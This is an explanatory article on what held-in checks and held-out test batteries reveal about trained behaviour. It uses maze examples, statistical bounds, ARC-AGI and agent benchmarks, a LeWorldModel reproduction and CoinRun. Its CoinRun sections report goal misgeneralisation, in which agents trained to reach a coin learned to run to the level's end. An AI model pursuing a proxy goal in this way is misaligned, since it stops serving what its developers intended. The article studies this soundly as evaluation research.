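# What held-in checks and held-out test batteries can show about trained behaviour

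## Two kinds of test and what each one samples

A machine learning system's behaviour comes from training on examples or simulated tasks, not from a programmer's instructions, so developers find out what training has produced mainly by testing the system. They can test it on the kind of task it trained on, or on other tasks that they set aside beforehand. Good scores on the kind of task it trained on show that the training worked, but no number of these tasks can establish whether the behaviour carries over to other situations.

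In an invented example, a team trains a software agent to find its way out of mazes. A program generates each maze by carving corridors that never loop into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, then placing the agent in one cell and a green exit tile in another. It can produce far more mazes than anyone could list. The agent practises on 100,000 of them by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and the training strengthens whatever led to reward. The team then runs two tests. In the first, it counts how many of 300 new mazes from the same program the agent solves. In the second, it gives the agent 50 mazes that a designer drew by hand, some with looping corridors, some with wide open halls and some with a red exit.

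A *world family* is every world, task or scenario that one generator or recipe can produce, such as all the mazes the program can make or all the ethical dilemmas that can be written to one template. The *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which training draws cases from the family. It is distinct from the family because a generator may be able to produce a certain kind of maze but do so only once in a million draws. A *held-in check* is a test on the world family used in training. A *battery* is a fixed set of test items, the same for every system, like the 50 puzzles. A *generalisation claim* is a statement that learned behaviour carries over to cases outside a named training set or world family. Naming the set or family matters because "it can solve mazes it never practised on" and "it can solve mazes this generator could never make" are both generalisation claims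 but need different evidence.

### Seen mazes, fresh mazes and puzzles from outside

The easiest held-in check is to rerun the agent on mazes it trained on. A failure points to a faulty reward or to training that stopped too early. A pass shows little, because an agent that had only stored a list of moves for each of its 100,000 training mazes would also pass. Reinforcement-learning researchers still tested agents on their training data for a long time, a practice Chollet (2019) complained about in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper on how to evaluate AI systems.

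A *fresh in-family test* uses newly drawn mazes from the same generator. Stored moves are useless on these mazes, so a pass shows that the agent has learned something general about the mazes this generator produces. Chollet calls this local generalisation, the handling of new points from a known distribution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three requirements for inferring expected performance on new draws from a test score: the test data must be independent of the system, the draws must be independent and from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A fresh in-family test can meet all three. It then supports a generalisation claim, but only that the agent will do about as well on further mazes that this generator produces with the same probabilities.

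*ABD* (2026) contains a careful version of such a test. In this benchmark, a language model must find a logical rule that fits several small worlds. Each problem also has five worlds that the model never sees. The same procedure generates these worlds and the ones in the prompt, with sizes and densities in the same ranges. The paper describes the result as generalisation under a matching distribution.

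Whether test items are really new needs checking. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an audio project in which each row of data held a pair of performances. No pair appeared in both the training and test rows, but performance A could be paired with B in training and with C in the test. A maze generator that built its mazes from a set of ready-made rooms would have the same leak.

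A test can differ from the training family in many ways. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorts generalisation tests by which part of the environment changes when the trained agent runs. For example, repainting the walls changes what the agent observes, while making the floor slippery changes how the environment responds to its moves. An agent may cope with one change and not the other, so the claim that it "works outside the training family" is too vague for any test to support.

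### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the agent solves all 300 fresh mazes. Let $p$ be the probability that it fails on a maze drawn from the training distribution. The chance of 300 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 0.05 when $p \approx 0.00994$. An agent with a failure rate above about 1% would solve all 300 less than one time in twenty, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the agent solves all $n$ mazes in a test, the bound is close to $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 mazes.

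The estimate is less precise when some runs fail. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that the gap between measured and true average loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test cases. With 300 mazes, the gap could be up to about 8 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence, and halving it takes four times as many mazes.

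Every probability in this calculation is for mazes drawn from the training distribution. Suppose one generated maze in 10,000 contains a wide open hall, and the agent fails in every such maze. A sample of 300 mazes will contain no hall 97% of the time. The agent's failure rate under the training distribution is at least 0.01%, so a bound of 1% can be correct even though the agent would fail every time in a building made of open halls.

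The battery has a different statistical problem, because a designer chose the 50 puzzles instead of drawing them at random from a stated population. If the agent solves all 50, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, but that bound applies to the puzzles such a designer would go on to choose, and nobody has defined that population. A perfect score is evidence about puzzles that resemble these in the relevant ways, but the formula can't determine which ways are relevant, so that requires a separate argument.

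### How far the result travels

One mathematical result does connect performance on the training family to performance elsewhere. Write $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the distribution of cases on which somebody wants to use the agent. Let the loss be a number between 0 and 1 (here 1 for a failure and 0 for a solved maze), and let the risks $R_P$ and $R_Q$ be the average losses under the two distributions. Then

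$$|R_P - R_Q| \le d_{TV}(P,Q), \qquad d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits the bound, in its one-sided form for classifiers, to Ben-David and colleagues. The bound follows from an equivalent definition in *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020), which takes the largest gap between a function's averages under $P$ and $Q$, over all functions with values from −1 to 1, and halves it. If $\ell$ is the loss, $2\ell - 1$ is such a function, and half the gap between its averages is $|R_P - R_Q|$, so $|R_P - R_Q|$ cannot exceed the total variation distance.

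Suppose 90% of the mazes in use come from the generator as before and 10% are of a kind it never makes. The distance is 0.1, and an agent that fails on 1% of generated mazes will fail on at most 11% of the mixture. That guarantee is useful, but if none of the mazes in use could have come from the generator, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any failure rate from 0 to 100%.

An agent can still succeed in a new setting when the bound is uninformative. If the new mazes differ from the old only in the colour of their walls, the two distributions do not overlap at all, yet an agent that ignores wall colour performs just as well. *Domain Adaptation* (2009) notes more generally that the distance can be large even where adaptation should be easy. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a related bound that also becomes uninformative when the two distributions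 share no cases, and tightens it in that case only by adding assumptions. The correct response may also change between settings. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a version of the bound with an extra term for the distance between the right answers in the two settings, which matters if, say, the reward moves from the exit to another tile.

*Domain Adaptation* replaces total variation with a distance that depends on which rules the learner could have learned. For each pair of those rules, it compares how often the two disagree under $P$ with how often they disagree under $Q$. The distance is the largest difference found. If none of the rules responds to wall colour, differences in wall colour don't affect the distance. But a large neural network can represent so many rules that some pairs will generally agree everywhere on the training family and disagree often elsewhere,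 which makes the distance large again.

### Rules that agree on every world in the family

The maze generator always paints the exit green. An agent that takes the shortest route to the exit and one that takes the shortest route to the green tile therefore make the same moves and get the same score in every generated maze. Any held-in result is equally probable under both hypotheses about what the agent seeks, so by Bayes' rule the test leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many new mazes it uses. Any reason to believe that the agent seeks the exit must come from a theory of what training tends to favour, an examination of the network's internals, or a maze where the exit and the green tile are in different places.

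*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that when test cases come from the training distribution, every correlation that held in training also holds in the test. The test therefore estimates performance on that distribution well, but a system that relies on an accidental correlation also gets full marks. This happened in CoinRun, a generated platform game in which an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin was during training.

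A more detailed record of behaviour can sometimes distinguish agents that score the same. An agent that keeps one hand on the wall will reach the exit of any maze without loops, so given enough time it scores the same as an agent that plans a route. Their paths differ, though, so a team that looks at paths as well as scores can tell them apart without testing outside the family. This doesn't work for the exit-seeker and the green-seeker, because their paths within the family are also the same.

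*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares the two kinds of test on classifiers that flag malicious prompts. A classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier scored 0.997 on test prompts from the same datasets as its training prompts, but 0.912 when the researchers held out one whole dataset at a time. It therefore ranked 88 in 1,000 pairs wrongly instead of 3. The paper attributes the difference to patterns peculiar to each dataset, which a classifier can exploit in the first kind of test.

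### When a battery can bear a generalisation claim

To support a claim about other situations, a battery must consist of items from outside the training family, because the exit-seeker and the green-seeker can behave differently only on those items. Its scores must also not have guided development. *Selection* means using a test score to choose a checkpoint, setting, dataset or method without training on the test items. For example, the maze team might train twenty agents and keep the one that solves the most of the 50 puzzles. No puzzle has entered the training data, but part of the winner's score is luck on these particular puzzles, and the luck grows with the number of agents compared. A test is *held-out* in the full sense when the team has kept it out of training and out of every development decision. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recommends keeping test data in a "vault" that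 stays shut until the end of the analysis.

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability of a system to handle situations it has not met. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. A system can have the first ability without the second, because a developer who has seen the tasks can build in the answers. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) describes a clear case on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%. Its developers had written policies by hand for the benchmark's particular tasks. For instance, the agent opened a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This was a reasonable way to automate known tasks, but the score is misleading as evidence about web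 tasks in general, because the developers already knew the benchmark's tasks when they wrote the policies.

Chollet concluded that the tasks in a test battery for broad abilities should be unknown to both the system and its developers. Adding more tasks to a public benchmark does not achieve this. In his view, neither does using new levels from a known generator, because developers who have the generator can produce as much training data as they like.

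Several 2026 papers on agents and puzzle solvers show that the two conditions are separate. *DarwinX* (2026) evolved a harness, the software around a language model that manages its tools and context, on 94 command-line tasks. It then froze the harness and ran it once on 41 other tasks from the same environment family. During evolution, the score on the subset of tasks used for screening rose from 0.505 to 1.000. The agent solved 28 of the 41 other tasks, or 68.3%. No score on those tasks had influenced the search, so 68.3% is a fair but rough estimate for that family (Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 21 percentage points either way), and it is not evidence about other families.

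*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The solver scored 76.11% on the 120 public evaluation puzzles used for final tuning and 72.9% on puzzles that had played no part in development. The paper interprets the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. That may be right, but a score near 76% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 3-point gap could be due to chance. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) used the same 400 public puzzles to choose its settings and compare methods, with none held out, as it acknowledges. It also reports that the methods ranked the same with a second language model. This is some evidence against overfitting to one model, but weaker evidence against overfitting to the puzzles.

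The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) designed the *ARC-AGI-3* benchmark to meet both conditions. It consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must work out. 25 games are public and 110 are private, and the Foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, with little overlap in mechanics. To check for novelty, the designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

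In early trials, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness raised a model's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0.0% to 97.1%, but the score on another game, BP35, stayed at 0.0%. The Foundation concludes that performance on seen games does not transfer to unseen ones. However, neither game is among the three it names as the builders' targets, so these figures look more like transfer that worked on one game and failed on the other.

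Whether an item lies outside the training family also depends on what the developer has trained on. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company can generate millions of look-alike tasks and cover the space a private test is drawn from, without ever seeing the test. *Contamination* is a cruder problem, in which the training data contain test items or close copies of them. When the Foundation checked Google's Gemini 3, the model used the correct number-to-colour code for the older ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. ARC material was evidently well represented in the training data, though this does not show that the private puzzles were.

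The broader the claim, the further outside the family the items must lie. *AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes four levels of claim. A claim about one fixed distribution needs new samples from that distribution, and a claim about one task under changing conditions needs samples from a shifted distribution. A claim about a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs unseen tasks, and a claim of full generality needs unseen domains. Of the 17 agent benchmarks the paper examined, 5 had a suitable held-out set or an announced plan for one.

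### Reading the two results together

A team that runs both tests can get four combinations of pass and fail. Here, "pass" means reaching a threshold the team fixed in advance, and we assume the battery meets both conditions.

| | Battery passed | Battery failed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-in check passed | Supports a claim that the trained behaviour extends to cases like those in the battery, provided the baseline is clearly lower | The training worked within its family; the result counts against any claim that covers the battery's items |
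| Held-in check failed | The battery score cannot be credited to the training; look for earlier abilities, easy items or a faulty test | The training did not work, so there is no learned behaviour whose spread could be tested |

The *baseline* is the score that a system without the training in question, or a simple rule, gets on the same test. Without it, even a pass on both the held-in check and the held-out battery is hard to interpret. A language model may have been able to solve hand-drawn mazes before the team began, in which case the training taught it the generator's mazes and its battery score reflects an old ability. The same problem is obvious when a model fails the held-in check but passes the battery, because the behaviour that was supposed to spread is missing where the team taught it. If the battery score has still risen above the baseline, the training changed something, perhaps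 only the format of the answers or the number of attempts.

Trained models fairly often pass tests within the family of problems they trained on and fail tests outside it. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained language models on 2,000 problems that were close in meaning, then tested them on problems increasingly distant from those. Scores rose on the nearest problems, rose less as distance increased, and fell on the farthest. Testing only on nearby problems would have shown an improvement and missed the losses.

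In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI report gains on both kinds of test. They trained an open-weight language model on 363 long office-type tasks and kept 40 more from the same collection as what they call a "pipeline check". The model passed 4 of those 40 tasks (10.0%) before training and 11 (27.5%) after. They treat this as confirmation that the training had an effect and base their wider claim on five outside benchmarks, where the trained model scored 2.8 to 9.6 points above the untrained baseline.

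The largest gain on an outside benchmark came on Toolathlon, which tests multi-step tool use, but that benchmark was also the least independent of the training setup. The training tasks reused some of its tool software, and its public scores had influenced the choice of base model and of the teacher model that supplied example solutions. SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, provides better evidence because the training set contained no software-engineering tasks. The score there rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and the share of runs in which the model formally tested its own work rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. A 5.8-point rise over 731 tasks is larger than chance in the selection of tasks would usually produce. But Mehta and colleagues claim no statistical significance because they trained the model only once, and a single run cannot show how much the gain would vary between training runs.

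## A world model whose evaluation was faulty

A world model is a learned simulator. Given the current state of an environment and an action, it predicts what happens next, so an agent can try out plans inside the model before acting. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe one that learns from video frames and the actions taken between them. A neural network called the encoder turns each frame into a list of 192 numbers, its embedding $z_t$. Another network, the predictor, takes $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ and outputs a guess $\hat z_{t+1}$ at the next embedding. Training minimises

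$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda R(Z).$$

If training minimised only the squared prediction error, the encoder could give every frame the same embedding, making the predictions perfect but useless. This is called collapse. The anti-collapse term $R$ prevents it by penalising a batch of embeddings $Z$ whose distribution is far from Gaussian. To plan, the software encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the goal's.

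LeWorldModel compared worst with other methods on TwoRoom, the simplest environment in its paper, where a dot must move between two rooms through one door. It reached about 87% of its goals there, while comparable methods reached 97–100%. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tried to reproduce three claims about TwoRoom: that a linear formula can recover the dot's position from the embedding, that planning reaches about 87% of goals, and that the published configuration produces such a model. Singh rewrote the training program instead of rerunning the original script, and trained four models at about six dollars each. The position claim held up immediately, with a correlation of 0.9988 compared with the published 0.996, but the training itself appeared to fail.

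### Two loss curves that disagreed

After each pass over the data, Singh's program ran a fresh in-family test, measuring the prediction loss on clips from a tenth of the dataset that it had kept out of training. In three of the four runs, this loss swung by more than its average and showed no trend over ten passes, so Singh concluded that the predictor was not converging. The program had also written the loss on the training clips to the same log file. That loss was flat or falling in each of those runs, but Singh did not look at it for a week.

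A low training loss beside a high evaluation loss usually suggests overfitting, where a model does well on its training clips and badly on new ones. But here the program had also measured each loss in a different mode, and some layers in networks like this one compute differently in training mode and evaluation mode. Singh therefore scored the same fixed weights on both training and reserved clips in each mode. Overfitting would raise the loss on reserved clips in either mode, while a fault in the evaluation procedure would raise the loss in evaluation mode on either set of clips.

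| How Singh measured the loss | Model from the released configuration | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation mode, reserved clips | 1.4585 | 4.6034 |
| Evaluation mode, training clips | 1.4791 | 4.5525 |
| Training mode, reserved clips | 0.3077 | 0.0151 |
| Training mode, training clips | 0.2975 | 0.0149 |

For the corrected model, the loss depended far more on the mode than on the clips. Changing the mode moved the loss by 4.59. Changing the clips moved it by about 0.05, or 1%, in evaluation mode. In training mode, where the loss was 0.015, changing the clips moved it by about 0.0003, and the sign of that difference varied between measurements. Evaluation mode also distorted the anti-collapse term. For the model trained from the released configuration, this term was 107.1 in evaluation mode and 3.0 in training mode. The spread of the embeddings stayed healthy throughout training,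 but anyone watching only the evaluation figures would have thought the embeddings were going badly wrong.

The table shows that the fault lies in the mode, but not which layer is responsible. Training mode also turns on dropout, which randomly blanks part of the network's signals. But dropout normally makes predictions worse, so it can't explain why evaluation mode was about 300 times worse.

### Stale statistics in one layer

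Singh traced the fault to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each number $x$ passing through it. Leaving out a small constant and a learned rescaling, it computes

$$y = \frac{x - m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

In training mode, the layer computes the mean $m$ and variance $v$ from the current batch of clips. In evaluation mode, it uses running averages that it stored during training. In the corrected model the stored variance was about 0.00019, so evaluation mode divided by its square root, about 0.014, which multiplied any error in the stored mean by about 72. If the weights had moved enough to make that mean wrong by 0.01, the output would have shifted by about 0.7, and the loss squares the error.

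This explanation requires both a tiny stored variance and weights that are still changing. Singh could test it because a programming mistake had made the learning rate in one run fall a hundredfold and then rise again. When the rate was lowest, the weights barely changed and the two modes gave the same loss. As the rate rose, the evaluation loss climbed to 186 times the training loss. The model that Maes and colleagues released has the same kind of layer, but its stored variance is about 90 times larger and its two modes differ by only 9%.

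Singh then reset the stored averages and recomputed them from 100 to 200 training batches without changing any weights. The evaluation loss of the model trained from the released configuration fell from 1.4585 to 0.3064, almost exactly its loss in training mode. The corrected model's loss fell from 4.6034 to 0.0086. On a model whose averages were already accurate, the same procedure changed the loss by less than 2%. This is strong evidence that inaccurate stored averages caused the high evaluation loss in Singh's models. It is still not known why their stored variance was so small. Singh trained for ten passes, as the original paper's appendix specifies, but the published configuration specifies a hundred. Singh did not test whether this difference matters.

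The faulty measurement had ranked the two models in the wrong order. Before the repair, the corrected model's loss looked three times worse than the other's, but afterwards it was 36 times lower. The other model really was stuck, with a training loss near 0.30 for all ten passes. This problem was unrelated to the measurement. Each prediction covered five steps of movement, but Singh's program gave the predictor only one of the five actions. The original code supplies all five, though the configuration files don't show this. Supplying all five, and scaling images and actions as the original code does, removed the plateau. The neglected training loss therefore contained evidence of two faults, one in the evaluation and one in the early training runs.

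The evaluation loss also affected checkpoint selection, because the program saved the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss as the "best" one. In the run with the cycling learning rate, this was the checkpoint whose stored averages happened to be accurate, not necessarily the one with the best weights.

### Planning scores from a look-alike environment

Singh first measured planning in a 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom, built for quick tests on a laptop. The first three models' scores were all worse than those of random actions. The copy had the same two rooms, wall and red dot, but a slightly different border and door. A person could hardly tell it from the original, but the encoder gave it very different embeddings. The median distance from a frame of the copy to the nearest training frame was 61.03, compared with 2.43 between neighbouring training frames.

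Singh had in effect run an outside test without knowing it. The scores measured how well the models plan from images unlike any in their training, but Singh took them as evidence of a general failure to plan. With its normalisation recalibrated, one of the three models later reached 39 of 50 goals in the real environment, where random actions reached 9.

The models had passed a held-in check that ran throughout. It tested whether position could be read from the embedding and gave an $R^2$ of 0.99, but it used real frames, so it could not detect a fault in the copy. A held-in check only covers the parts of the pipeline that it shares with the test it is meant to support. Singh's program now measures the distance from evaluation frames to training frames before every planning run and reports no score if the median exceeds 1.0. In the real environment, the median is about 0.01.

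Singh also ran the released LeWorldModel weights through the same evaluation program, because a bad score from a model known to plan well would have pointed to a problem with the program or its settings. With the code repository's settings, which place the goal 25 frames ahead and allow 50 steps, the weights reached 42 of 50 goals. That is 84%, which is consistent with the published 87%. The paper's appendix gives 100 frames and 150 steps, and with those settings the same weights reached only 14%. One of Singh's own models reached 80% of these more distant goals, so they were achievable. Someone who had tried only the appendix's settings could easily have reported a failed reproduction.

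This control can go wrong too. In Singh's first attempt, the program supplied actions at the wrong scale, and the released weights scored 46% even though every automatic check passed. Singh noticed the error because 22 of the 27 misses ended farther from the goal than they had started. With the scale fixed and the repository's settings in use, Singh's corrected model reached 47 of 50 goals, five more than the released weights. That difference could be chance ($p = 0.06$), and Singh trained each configuration only once.

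### Why a poor score needs a working check

If an agent solves none of the puzzles in a held-out battery, its trained behaviour may not generalise to them, training may never have produced the behaviour, or the test software may be feeding the agent corrupted images. A held-in check run through the same software can make the last two explanations unlikely. Until someone runs that check, the zero score is not evidence about generalisation.

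Experimenters in other fields have the same problem. A psychologist who wants to know whether sadness makes people less generous might show half the participants a sad film, then ask everyone how sad they feel before measuring generosity. The question about sadness is a *manipulation check*. If the film made nobody sad and the two groups were equally generous, the psychologist can't conclude anything about the effect of sadness.

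The corresponding idea in drug trials is *assay sensitivity*, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. If a new drug and an established drug do equally well, both may have worked, or neither may have worked in this trial, perhaps because the patients were recovering anyway. If the trial also includes a placebo group and the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect. Singh's run with the released weights corresponds to the established drug, and the random actions correspond to the placebo.

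Reinforcement-learning researchers can use small benchmark environments in a similar way. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare them with laboratory mazes, which are used to study how rats learn, not how fast they finish. In their example, an agent trained with a simple algorithm learns to reach the goal of a small maze in 15 to 17 steps, which is close to optimal. An environment where good performance is known to be achievable is a useful sanity check, because an agent that fails there probably has a bug or a badly chosen setting. But one failure isn't conclusive. When Patterson and colleagues ran 30 agents with the same algorithm on the maze, the best and worst differed widely.

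### A diagnostic and a separate test

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, kept the two kinds of result apart in a study of group discussions between language models. Each model in a group holds a private piece of the evidence, and the evidence they all share points to the wrong answer. A controller selects what kind of message comes next: a challenge to the leading answer, a clarification, a request for new evidence, or a contribution from a model that has spoken little. One version of the controller is a small neural network, which Babu and colleagues trained by trying all four options at each point in discussions of all 65 tasks in the HiddenBench benchmark and recording which helped most.

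Groups with this controller had an average accuracy of 0.77. Because the training data came from the same tasks, Babu and colleagues call this result an in-domain diagnostic. They separately trained the network on five tasks, froze it and ran it on the other 60, where average accuracy was 0.73. They point out that the drop of about 0.04 combines the effect of withholding tasks with the difference between the two task sets. Running the all-task controller on the same 60 tasks would isolate the effect of withholding tasks.

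The diagnostic would have been most useful if the controller trained on five tasks had scored near 0.26 on the separate test, the approximate average for groups that simply spoke in turn. The diagnostic's 0.77 would then have shown that such a network can learn the job, and pointed to the small training set or poor transfer as the problem. In fact the controller scored 0.73, which is good evidence of transfer to other HiddenBench tasks but weaker evidence about tasks outside that benchmark. On a second benchmark of generated travel-planning problems, a controller of the same type scored 0.507, barely above the 0.498 of uncontrolled discussion. A set of fixed rules with no training averaged 0.83 on HiddenBench, so most of the gain over speaking in turn does not seem to depend on the learned controller.

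### Whether such checks are too easy

Nearly any trained system will pass a held-in check, so a pass often shows little, but a failure is informative. As an invented example, suppose a team is 80% confident that its training and measurement work. A working setup passes the check 99% of the time and a faulty one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the team's confidence only to 87%, while a failure lowers it to 9%.

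Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give a mathematical example of how little a pass can establish. Let $T^*(z,a)$ be the true next state when an agent takes action $a$ in state $z$, and suppose every training example comes from an expert who always takes the action $\pi(z)$. Then the predictor

$$\hat T(z,a) = T^*(z,\pi(z))$$

has zero error on all the expert's data, although it ignores the action it receives. It is useless for planning, because it predicts the same outcome for every action the planner might consider. New clips from the same expert would not expose the problem either. The test has to include familiar actions in states where the expert would not have taken them.

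Nam and colleagues built eight task variants on this principle and tested several world models on them, including LeWorldModel. In their TwoRoom variant, the dot follows a triangular route instead of heading for the door. Prediction error was lower than in the original task, but planning got worse for the models that learn from images. Planning stayed stable for models that received the dot's true position, which suggests that the learned embeddings were part of the problem.

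Singh also found that better prediction did not always mean better planning, in this case without changing the environment. Three models had prediction errors of 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, relative to assuming that nothing moves. On goals 25 frames ahead, they succeeded 78%, 84% and 94% of the time, so the more accurate models planned better. On goals 100 frames ahead, with the same limit of 50 steps, they succeeded 54%, 12% and 20% of the time, so the least accurate model planned best. That model was also the only one that used one past frame instead of three, so its lower accuracy may not be the cause. Still, choosing a model by prediction loss, even correctly measured, would have ruled out the best one for distant goals.

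## CoinRun and the agent that ignored the coin

A fresh in-family test can be run correctly and still not show what an agent has learned to do. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that OpenAI researchers built to measure how well agents handle levels they have not practised on. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and must run and jump past pits and monsters to a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin gives the only reward, and the level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

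A program builds each level from one of $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) numbers called seeds. The program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. It also picks the artwork. *Network Randomization* (2019), which trained agents to cope with visual changes, reports 34 backgrounds, 6 floors, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles. But the program always puts the coin at the far right of the level.

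### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) kept training and test levels separate, which many benchmarks at the time did not. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. They trained each agent for 256 million time steps, then measured its success on training levels and on unseen levels from the same generator, averaging over 10,000 attempts. They did all of this five times, with a simple three-layer network and with a deeper one.

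| Levels in training | Three-layer network: training levels | Three-layer network: unseen levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

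With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all the levels they had practised on but only two-thirds of the new ones. The deeper network's gap shrank to less than 2 percentage points at 4,000 levels and almost vanished at 16,000. The three-layer network needed 16,000 levels to get below 2 points. This was a sound in-family test on fresh levels, and it showed how many training levels an agent needs before it can play new levels from this generator as well as old ones.

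### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end of the level, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

More levels from the original generator would not have revealed this. The coin always stands at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the end must cross the same obstacles in the same direction. The agent heading for the end touches the coin when it arrives and gets the full reward, even if the coin had no influence on its moves. If the two agents are equally skilful, they get the same score on every level, like the exit-seeker and the green-seeker in the maze example.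 The backgrounds, floors and characters alone allow 1,020 combinations, but this variety doesn't help because the coin is in the same place in all of them.

Cobbe and colleagues' agents trained with the coin in the same fixed place, so a score of 98% on unseen levels is no evidence that they sought coins. The paper also introduced a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random around each level. An agent that just ran to the end would do badly there. But the researchers trained separate agents for that game, so its results can't show what the first agents had learned.

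### What counts as the wrong goal

This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. If the agent had walked into the first monster, that would have been a failure of capability instead. The reward was correct, since Langosco and colleagues only ever rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add that the system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. Without that condition, an agent that could not reach a moved coin might count as having the wrong goal.

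Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. Let $\tau$ be the agent's path in the new setting. They calculate one probability, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, by supposing that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward and averaging over many possible rewards. They calculate another, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, by supposing that it comes from a fixed rule for turning observations into actions, with no goal, and averaging over many such rules. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

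$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They tried this on scripted paths in a small grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

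Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't seeking it, but leaves several other goals possible, such as moving right or reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these two by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and kept going through it every time, which is strong evidence that it had learned to move right.

The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave a different result. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but they could not tell from the maps alone whether the coin mattered too. Moving the coin and opening the wall gave much clearer evidence about how the agent behaves than looking inside the network did.

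### Why 59% was not a partial success

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues at the company Aligned AI repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* (2023). They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end, then ran it on a battery of 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that the agent had partly learned to seek coins.

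They compared the trained agent with a baseline that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. This baseline got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because a character that keeps moving right bumps into many coins by accident. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. With 50,000 levels, the standard error of its score is about 0.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But the trained agent could avoid monsters and lava, so it probably survived long enough to bump into more coins. When Armstrong and colleagues watched it play, it went past coins and then jumped up and down against the right-hand wall.

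Making the coin invisible gives a better baseline, because the same agent keeps all its other skills. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than it would have missed invisible ones. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced their agent, which had a different training algorithm and network.

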